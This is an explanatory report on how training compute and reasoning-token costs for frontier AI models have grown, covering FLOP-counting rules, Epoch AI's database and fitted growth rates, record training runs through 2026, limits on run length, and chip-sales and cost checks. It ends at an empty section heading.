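# Growth in training compute and reasoning-token costs for frontier AI models, and how far it can compound over a decade

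## What is counted and how yearly growth compounds

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. Frontier language models are the most compute-intensive or most capable at their release. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that their training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The computation used for a single answer has also been rising since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working before they answer.

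Fivefold yearly growth, sustained for a decade, multiplies the starting amount by about 9.8 million. How useful that figure is depends on what is counted and how precisely we know the rate.

### How a language model is made and run

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for each possible next token. To produce text, software picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the function again.

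Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The developer runs the model over a huge collection of text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek pretrained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

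Several shorter stages usually follow. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small open model, lists five, including fine-tuning on selected examples and, at the end, reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek used a more elaborate process, in which it trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with fine-tuning and then RL, and afterwards trained one model to imitate them all.

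Inference means running the trained model to produce output. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes its two steps in detail. In the first, "prefill", the chips process all the input tokens in parallel and store intermediate results for reuse. In the second, "decoding", the model generates output tokens one at a time, with a fresh pass through the model for each. Reasoning tokens are output tokens, and providers usually bill for them as such.

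Training a model with reinforcement learning (RL) includes inference, because the model has to generate attempts at problems before its parameters can be updated. A lab that trains a model on long reasoning problems therefore pays for many reasoning tokens before any customer uses the model.

### Two rules for counting operations

Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token that passes through the model. A model with N parameters thus needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training needs a backward pass too, in which software works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes 2N + 4N = 6N per training token. For D training tokens, the two rules are:

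- training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference FLOP ≈ 2 × N × number of tokens processed

Both go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). *NITP* (2026), a paper on pretraining methods, still treats the factor of six as common practice.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The rule therefore gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

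Newer models need one more piece of care. Many are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token, and it is the active ones that do arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its model database, accordingly tells users of the rule to count active experts only. For V4-Pro:

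6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This estimate is about 31 times GPT-3's training compute, and it covers only pretraining, not DeepSeek's RL or final merging stage. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10²⁶, which is 33 times too high, an error equal to more than two years of growth at fivefold a year.

The inference rule gives 2 × 49 billion, or 98 billion, FLOP for each token V4-Pro processes. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP, and an answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 2 × 10¹⁵, forty times as much. Pretraining takes 6ND FLOP, which equals 2N × 3D, so serving users takes as much computation as pretraining once the model has processed three times its training tokens. For V4-Pro, this is about 100 trillion tokens.

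*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies the same count of two FLOP per parameter to RL and adds the passes of helper models, such as a "critic" that assigns a value to each token. In the simplest case, where the main model generates each token once and then trains on it once, each token takes 2N FLOP to generate and 6N to train on. If the developer discards many of the attempts, generation takes up a larger share of the compute.

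These rules are fairly accurate for short texts. Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it, because their models worked with about a thousand tokens at a time. As a fraction of the compute they counted, the omitted part is roughly the context length divided by twelve times the model's internal width. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count for Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with a context of 4,096 tokens, that is 12% above 6ND.

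The 2N estimate of FLOP per token is best read as a floor. The longer a model reasons, the further its compute per token rises above 2N, because each new token has more context to look back on. In a model with a width of 8,192 and ordinary attention, attention over a million-token context would take on average about ten times as much compute per token as everything else, and about twenty times as much for the last token. This is why DeepSeek redesigned its attention mechanism. At that length, V4-Pro needs only 27% of the FLOP per token of its predecessor V3.2, although it has more active parameters.

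FLOP counts are also an imperfect guide to cost in dollars. Epoch AI's model of inference suggests that memory speed, rather than arithmetic, usually limits decoding, because the chips must fetch the model's weights again for every step (about 500 gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model in a 4-bit format). Providers serve hundreds of users at once so that they share each fetch. The Epoch data behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* also count low-precision and high-precision operations the same, though chips perform low-precision ones faster.

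People outside the laboratory often don't know N or D. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed per chip, and the fraction of peak speed that real runs achieve, typically 30–50%. Even the estimates it labels "confident" are uncertain by a factor of three in either direction.

### Why training budgets affect the price of a token

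With a fixed number of FLOP, a developer can train a large model on little data or a smaller one on more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split between parameters and training tokens, and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute.

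Under their rule, a hundredfold increase in training compute means ten times the parameters and ten times the data, so each token at inference takes only ten times as much computation. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, but this ratio minimises only the cost of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers deliberately train small models on far more data to make them cheap to run. Developers pay for training once and can spread that cost over all their users, but they pay for inference with every use.

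### Four costs that people confuse

People who disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper are often measuring different things. *Tokens per task* is how much text a model processes and generates to do one job. *Price per token* is what the provider charges for each token. *Cost per task* is the product of the two, in practice summed over input and output tokens because they have different prices. The *cost of reaching a fixed level of performance* is the cost per task of the cheapest model that can achieve a given score, and that model may change every few months.

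The numbers below are invented.

| | Year 1, best model | Year 2, best model | Year 2, small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the same test | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Tokens per task | 10,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $20 | $10 | $2 |
| Cost per task | $0.20 | $1.00 | $0.04 |

For a customer who always uses the best model, the price per token halves but tokens per task rise tenfold, so the bill rises fivefold. For a customer who was happy with a score of 50%, the bill falls fivefold, even though the small model uses more tokens than the old one did. The cost of a fixed result can therefore fall while token counts rise.

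Real data show the same pattern. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on several benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025, multiplying the tokens used by token prices at the time. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

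Changes in price per token can overstate or understate how much the cost of using a model has fallen. Epoch AI had earlier found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the milestone. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting tokens, since a reasoning model can have a low price per token and still be expensive to use, though they also studied a later period and more models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example of the opposite. A score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have become roughly three times as expensive.

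A fixed level of performance gets cheaper partly because smaller models catch up with larger ones. In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that model's base version performs on a par with V4-Pro's, though it has 8 or 16 billion active parameters and V4-Pro has 49 billion. By the 2N rule, it needs between a sixth and a third of the computation per token. Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models, however. Epoch AI notes that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

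### From a yearly rate to a decade

If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of g² in two years and g¹⁰ in ten. People also commonly state this rate as a doubling time, which is 12 × log 2 ÷ log g months, or as orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which is log₁₀ g. Orders of magnitude are the easiest to extend because they add up, so 0.7 a year makes 7 in a decade, which is a factor of ten million.

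| Yearly factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth in ten years | Time to match ten years at 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | about 10 million | 10 years |
| 4.4× | 5.6 months | 0.64 | about 2.7 million | 10.9 years |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 | about 59,000 | 14.6 years |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 0.40 | about 9,500 | 17.6 years |

The growth rates in the top and bottom rows are both plausible. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 5× per year since 2020, and that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5× per year. Because the first rate is twice the second, the results after ten years differ by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

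Smaller disagreements about the growth rate also matter. Growth of 4.4 times a year is only 12% below 5, a gap that two careful analysts could easily have, but it lowers the ten-year total by almost three quarters because the difference compounds every year. An error in the starting point matters much less because it doesn't compound. If today's largest training run were three times smaller than Epoch AI thinks, the projection for ten years out would also be three times smaller.

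The same uncertainty looks smaller in the last column. At 4.4× a year, compute reaches the ten-million mark about ten months later than at 5×. The difference between 5× and 4.4× is therefore large when estimating how much compute there will be in a given year, but small when estimating when a given amount will arrive. The difference between 5× and 2.5× is large for both estimates.

The growth rate may not stay constant. Five years at 5× followed by five at 2.5× give about 305,000-fold growth, 3% of what ten years at 5× would give. When a quantity is the product of two others, its yearly growth factor is the product of theirs. For example, if tokens per task triple every year while the price per token halves, cost per task grows by 1.5× a year. Over a decade, that is about 58-fold growth in cost per task, compared with 59,000-fold growth in tokens per task.

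A counting error distorts the growth rate only if its proportional size changes over time. If every estimate is 12% too low because it leaves out attention, the growth rate is unaffected. But suppose a series counts only pretraining and shows fourfold growth over a period in which RL went from almost no compute to as much as pretraining. Total training compute would have grown about eightfold.

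## Databases of training runs and the growth rates they give

The usual growth rates for training compute, four- to fivefold a year, come from Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models, which goes back to 1950. Epoch estimates the compute used to train each model where it can find enough information. A growth rate is the slope of a line through a selection of these estimates, so it depends on which models are selected and how good the estimates are.

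### Which models count

A model gets into the database if reliable documentation of it exists, if it learned from data, and if someone actually trained it. Studies of trends mostly use a smaller set of "notable" models, of which there were 1,102 in early December 2026, according to Our World in Data. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation, a model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

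- it advanced the state of the art, usually on a recognised benchmark
- it has more than 5,000 citations
- it had over a million monthly users
- it was historically significant
- it cost more than a million dollars to train (in 2023 dollars), or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher
- Epoch AI's staff judge it to be as notable as the others.

These rules have changed. The database's main page, Epoch AI's *AI Models*, still lists an older threshold of 1,000 citations. Epoch AI's 2024 study of growth rates used that threshold and had no cost rule. The cost rule selects expensive models, nearly all of which are recent, so adding it probably makes the fitted line a little steeper.

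Staff find new models through a weekly automated search, company announcements, leaderboards and literature reviews. They aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but obscure ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and patchy well below the frontier. Epoch AI thinks the number of published models above 10²³ FLOP could easily be four times its projections, which cover only notable models. Such gaps hardly affect trends that use only the largest models.

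### Where the compute figures come from

Few developers report their training compute, though Inflection AI gave a figure of 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2 when it announced the model. Epoch AI has to estimate the figure for most other models. It prefers to count operations from parameters and training tokens, as in the 6ND rule, and used this method to estimate 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

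When those details are missing, the hardware may do instead. OpenAI disclosed that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. The chip's peak speed is 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and Epoch AI assumes that training reached 30% of it:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

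Both the precision and the 30% are assumptions, because OpenAI gave neither. For GPT-4, even the hardware and the training time come from second-hand reports.

Sometimes a model's training compute can be estimated only from its training cost. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI estimates a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

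When none of these is available, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute that would normally produce the model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI held back the known compute of several models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

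Benchmark scores are least informative about training compute for the newest models. Training methods improve, so a newer model needs less compute to reach a given score, and a curve fitted to older models overestimates how much it used. Training compute is even harder to estimate for reasoning models, because part of their score comes from the tokens they generate while answering. Epoch AI therefore gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it thinks all three probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

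Each entry has a confidence label. With 90% probability, "confident" estimates are within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of about 31. The documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, that label puts GPT-4's training compute between 7 × 10²³ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a nearly thousandfold range around a central value of 2.1 × 10²⁵.

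Epoch AI's pages sometimes give different estimates for the same model. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, while its table of notable models gives 2.1 × 10²⁶, more than three times as much. For xAI's Grok 3, the list gives 4.6 × 10²⁶ and the table gives 3.5 × 10²⁶.

### The fitted rates

Epoch AI calculates growth rates by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's training compute against publication date. Most of the rates below come from its 2024 study, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, and the others come from later updates.

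| Selection | Period | Yearly growth | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× |
| Notable models, updated | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× (headline: 4.4×) | 4.3× to 5.2× |
| Ten largest models at the time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× |
| Ten largest models at the time | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4× to 12.2× |
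| Ten largest language models at the time | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× |
| Frontier language models, updated | since 2020 | 5× | 4× to 6× |

The second row has two rates because Epoch AI's page gives 4.4× a year in its headline and 4.7×, from 428 models, in a regression table further down. Our World in Data put the rate at roughly 4.3× in December 2026.

Across all notable models, release date explains about 60% of the variation in the logarithm of training compute. Models released at nearly the same time can differ enormously. In the summer of 2025, xAI released Grok 4, trained with an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and less than a month later OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, trained with 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 900 times less. With hundreds of models spread over 15 years, the growth rate can still be estimated fairly precisely, but estimates over short periods are much less certain.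 For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI's best estimate was 4.4× a year, with an interval from 1.5× to 11.8×.

These intervals also don't account for the possibility that Epoch AI underestimated training compute more for recent models than for older ones. If it did, the true slope is steeper than the fitted one.

The rate of 5× a year for frontier language models is the most relevant one for projecting the largest runs. Epoch AI gives its interval as 4× to 6×. Over ten years, compute would grow about a million-fold at 4× a year and about 60 million-fold at 6×.

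Much higher rates on secondary sites are mistakes. Epoch AI's dashboard shows growth of about 10,000-fold among the five largest language models since 2020, which is what 5× a year produces in 5.7 years. A rate of 44× a year would have produced 2.5 billion-fold growth in that time, so that figure is probably 4.4× with the decimal point missing. Longterm Wiki, which copies numbers from Epoch AI, lists a rate of 100,000× a year. The same page gives 199.5× for the growth in Nvidia chips and 23.4× for performance per dollar. These three numbers are ten to the power of 5, 2.3 and 1.37, so the site's software seems to have treated yearly growth factors as orders of magnitude.

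### Why the selection rule changes the slope

The notable models include many small ones. In August 2023, five months after GPT-4, Intel Labs published a robotics model called Swift that took 5.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to train, less than several vision models had used in 2012. Such models lower the recent end of the trend line, which reduces the estimated growth rate. Counting only models that ranked among the ten largest at the time excludes them and raises the estimate for 2010 to 2024 from 4.1× to 5.3× a year.

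In 2017 the largest language models used far less training compute than the largest AI models overall. At the end of 2019 the largest run in Epoch AI's table was AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, at 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 overtook it in May 2020 with 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A line fitted to language models from 2017 onwards includes this period of catching up and gives a growth rate of 9.5× a year. From mid-2020 the rate is 5.0× a year, because language models were by then the largest models and could grow only as fast as developers could enlarge the biggest runs. Projecting the 9.5× rate forwards would assume that language models were still catching up.

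The start date matters outside language too. Epoch AI compared a single straight line with a line that bends, using a statistical score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra complexity. For all notable models neither was reliably better. For the ten largest, the bent line won in every one of 1,000 random resamplings of the data, with the bend around 2018 and a slope of 4.2× a year afterwards. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that experiments before then were small compared with the computers available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. (OpenAI's much steeper estimate of 2018 came from that earlier period.)

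The 4.2× figure depends on excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two models that play the board game Go. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute went on simulating games. With them included, the growth rate after 2018 was only 3.3×, because two very large runs in 2017 made later growth look slower. The more recent table lists them at 3.4 × 10²⁰ and 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, well below a Google translation system from 2016, so Epoch AI must have revised them sharply downwards. Correcting two entries can therefore matter as much as the choice between 4× and 5×.

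The slope from 2010 to 2024 stays between 5.2× and 5.4× for any frontier group of 5 to 20 models, and Epoch AI found similar stability when it broke the trend down into its causes. Changing how the group is defined has a larger effect. An older definition, which included models trained with well above the average compute for a two-year window, gave 3.7× on the same data. Small models lower that average, so the older definition included models much smaller than the largest.

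Selecting the largest models also has a drawback. If Epoch AI has no figure for one of the actual top five, a smaller model takes its place, and the trend line is too low at the point where people want to extrapolate it.

### The record since 2025

As of early December 2026, the largest known training run is that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's data, puts it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The previous record-holder was Grok 4. The table compares the training compute of some record-holders since GPT-3 with growth of 5× a year.

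| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Months since row above | Growth since row above | Growth at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | | | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 34 | 68× | 96× |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 9 | 2.4× | 3.3× |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 14 | 7.0× | 6.5× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5 | 1.4× | 2.0× |
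| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 14 | 1.9× | 6.5× |

The record grew 1.9-fold in the 14 months after Grok 4, or about 1.7× a year. At 5× a year it would have reached 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 3.5 times the estimate for Astra. The shortfall could mean that growth has slowed, the largest runs are missing from the database, or the estimates are wrong.

The record does rise in jumps. For more than 14 months after GPT-3 it rose only 1.2-fold, and then Google's FLAN 137B raised it to 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It didn't move between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 3. Just before either jump, growth would have seemed to have stopped. But Astra is itself a jump, and it still left the record well short of the trend line. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it was OpenAI's largest training run ever.

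Extrapolating from GPT-3 gives another comparison, one that doesn't rely on Grok 4. Epoch AI did this in 2024 to check its growth rate, and the results at 4× and 5× a year came close to its estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Extending the extrapolation to September 2026 gives about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 4× a year and 8 × 10²⁷ at 5×. Astra's training compute is about half the lower figure.

### How wrong the estimates could be

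If the figures for Grok 4 and Astra both deserve the label "confident" and their errors are independent, each figure is accurate to within a factor of 3, and their ratio to within a factor of about 4.7. The 90% interval for growth between them then runs from 0.4× to 9×, which includes both no growth and the expected 6.5×. With "likely" estimates, the interval would be far wider.

OpenAI has disclosed very little that would narrow this down. European law requires a summary of training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, the highest option on the form. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 33 trillion tokens, would fall in the same category, though its pretraining took about 1% of the compute estimated for Astra. OpenAI's summary gives no parameter count or compute figure.

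More is known about the hardware. OpenAI said that it used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. (The article's text gives the figure as 100,000 server racks, but at 72 GPUs a rack that would be over seven million chips, several times the capacity of the largest known data centre.) Each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If training reached 40% of this peak, 100,000 chips would perform 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 109 days.

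That is a plausible length for a run, so the estimate for Astra is reasonable, though it could be too low. *GPT-6*, a page on the tracking site LifeArchitect, lists pretraining as running from about January to July 2026, but these dates are an outsider's guess. Six months on the same chips would give 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If OpenAI did most of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where the chips are about twice as fast, the total would be around 3.1 × 10²⁷, almost exactly on the 5× line. The public facts about Astra are therefore consistent with a marked slowdown, no slowdown, or anything in between.

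### How much could be missing

About half of the notable models have no compute figure, and Our World in Data notes that many of these are the newest leading models. The top seven models on its chart all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, and none come from Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable.

One outside guess, based on the hardware a leading laboratory could plausibly use, is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was trained with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This guess deserves less weight than even a speculative entry in the database. If it is right, Astra never held the record, but the record is still only 2.6 times Grok 4's training compute. The whole gap would close only if some laboratory had completed a run three and a half times the size of Astra's without giving outsiders enough information to estimate it.

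The database can also lag behind events. Epoch AI's summary of its main findings still names Grok 4 as the largest known run, although Epoch AI's data now has a larger figure for Astra. So the list of the top five in late 2026 may well change as more information arrives, and additions can only raise the compute of the top five.

### Whether growth has really slowed

Laboratories had good reasons to hold back. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. Josh You thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" to tie up that much of the company's computing capacity for months when it also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI's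 *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

Hardware would have made a run on the 5× line difficult, too. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the largest data centre in December 2025 could do just over 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month, or about 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At that rate, Astra would have taken a little over two months, and a run of 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied the whole site for about eight. A company could have done the larger run by spreading the work over several sites or using lower precision, but it would have been an unusually large commitment of hardware. That makes a hidden run of that size less likely.

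The largest runs have therefore probably grown more slowly than 5× a year since early 2025. The known record grew about 1.9× a year from Grok 3 to Astra, but that figure is too rough to use as a new trend because the errors are so large and so many models are missing. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis, to more than double the largest site's capacity by the end of 2026. It expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, about eleven times the figure for December 2025. If developers use these sites for single large runs, the record could quickly return to the old trend line.

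The published rate of 5× a year does not reliably show a recent change in growth. If the frontier grew at exactly 5× a year for five years and then at 1.7× a year for 14 months, with models spread evenly over the whole period, a straight line fitted to all of it would have a slope of 4.5× a year. That is well inside Epoch AI's interval of 4× to 6×. The dashboard can therefore correctly show 5× a year since 2020 even if the latest runs are growing much more slowly.

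Laboratories may still be buying more compute when the largest run grows by less. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put compute spending growth at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. That money also pays for experiments and serving users, which don't count towards the compute of a final training run.

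## Chip sales, training times and company accounts

A training run needs chips, time and money, and outsiders can check records of all three without knowing a model's size. Chip makers report their revenue, OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its computers draw, and Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares. Outsiders can use this evidence to test the fivefold growth rate and to set some bounds on how long such growth can last.

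### What makes a training run bigger

A hardware-based estimate of a run's training compute multiplies the number of chips, the running time, the speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed achieved. Raising any of the four increases the compute.

Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. The estimate is based on 38 models, each among the five largest when it was released.

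Chips have become faster at a similar rate. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Nvidia's B200 counts as 2.53 H100s and went on sale a little over two years after the H100, so peak speed per chip grew about 1.5× a year. If total compute grew fivefold, the remaining 2.4× must have come from using more chips or using them more efficiently.

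| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Longer runs | 1.4× | 21% |
| Faster chips | about 1.5× | 25% |
| More chips, and better use of them | about 2.4× | 54% |

The shares are fractions of logarithmic growth, because the factors multiply. Epoch AI attributes a larger share to longer training runs, about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. At the fitted growth rate of 4.2× a year for that period, a third would mean that runs lengthened by 1.6× a year. I wouldn't put much weight on the gap between a fifth and a third, because the periods differ and few developers disclose training times.

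Either way, bigger clusters were the main reason training compute grew. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiles data on more than 500 systems, also attributes the growth primarily to them. The biggest clusters now have more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city.

The performance of AI supercomputers gives a partial check on the total. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading machines doubled every nine months, or 2.5× a year. Longer training runs add a factor of 1.4, which brings growth to 3.5× a year. This is below the total, so developers must also have used a larger part of each machine, used it more efficiently or combined several. Single sites have grown faster lately. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year. With longer runs, that would allow training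 compute to grow 4.6× a year if developers used the whole site for one run.

### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Suppose a developer wants to finish a model by a certain date and can choose when to start. Starting earlier allows more months of computation but commits the whole run to older chips and algorithms. Beyond some training length, starting another month earlier loses more from using older chips and algorithms than it gains from the extra computation.

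If progress makes each month of training G times more valuable every year, a run of L years that ends on a fixed date achieves an amount proportional to L ÷ G^L. This amount is largest when the run lasts 1 ÷ ln G years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Epoch AI uses growth rates of 3× a year for algorithmic progress, which lets a developer get the same result with less computation, and 1.35× a year for price-performance, the computation a dollar of chips buys. Multiplying the two gives G = 4.05, so the best length for a training run is 12 ÷ ln 4.05, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

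Most of this effect comes from algorithms. If only chips improved, at 1.35× a year, the best length for a training run would be about 40 months. Algorithmic progress is the more uncertain input, with a range of 2× to 6× a year, which gives a best length of 12 months at the low end and less than 6 months at the high end.

A laboratory with a good reason to train for a year would lose little by exceeding the limit. With the central figures, a 12-month run achieves 94% as much as an 8.6-month run that ends on the same day, and an 18-month run achieves 70%.

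The argument also assumes that the developer commits to its chips and methods at the start of a run. An earlier version of Epoch AI's analysis included growing training budgets, which make it more attractive to wait before starting. If budgets tripled every year, the best run length would fall to about five months. Epoch AI now thinks budget growth matters less, because a developer can add new chips in the middle of a run. If the developer could also adopt better algorithms midway, the case for short runs would be even weaker.

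If training runs keep lengthening at the rate seen since 2020, they would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029, and a full year about twelve months after that. The trend implies a run of about seven months for a model released in September 2026. This is close to the outside guess of six months of pretraining for GPT-6 Astra, though the compute estimate for Astra is consistent with a run of less than four months.

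Whatever the exact limit, training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate for a decade. Ten more years at 1.4× would stretch a seven-month run to almost 17 years. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to 3.6× a year, and the ten-year total would fall from 9.8 million-fold to about 340,000-fold. To stay at 5×, developers would have to multiply the number of chips by about 3.3 a year instead of 2.4, either by building clusters faster or by spreading each run over more clusters.

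### Checking the money against the compute

Growth in training compute should equal growth in training cost multiplied by growth in price-performance. If the cost of a frontier run grows 3.5× a year and price-performance grows 1.49× a year, compute should grow about 5.2× a year, which is close to the 5× estimated from individual models.

The match is partly coincidental, because the two rates cover different periods. Using the price-performance figure of 1.35× from the analysis of run lengths gives a product of 4.7×. Supercomputer prices support this lower price-performance figure. Epoch AI found that the cost of leading machines doubled every 13 months while their performance doubled every nine, which implies that a dollar bought about 1.33× as much performance as it had a year earlier. Both products still fall within the 4× to 6× interval for frontier language models.

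Price-performance also improves unevenly, which a yearly average doesn't show. The table below totals Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia sales for two quarters a year apart.

| Nvidia AI chips | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | −3% |
| H100-equivalents | 0.83 million | 2.37 million | 2.9× |
| Estimated cost to buyers | $23.1 billion | $39.5 billion | 1.7× |

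Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips but almost three times as much computing power, because customers had switched from the H100 generation to the faster Blackwell generation. Excluding the H20, a slow model for the Chinese market that made up a quarter of the chips sold in 2024, the number sold rose 28%. Computing power per dollar rose about 1.7× in one year, but this can't be used as a yearly rate because a new generation doesn't arrive every year.

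Training cost is harder to extrapolate than training compute. In August 2025, renting an H100 on a three-year contract cost about $1.30 per hour. At that price, the computation estimated for Astra would cost roughly $0.9 billion, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. If that cost grew 3.5× a year for ten years, it would reach about $250 trillion, roughly twice the world's current annual output.

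### How much computing power chip makers sell

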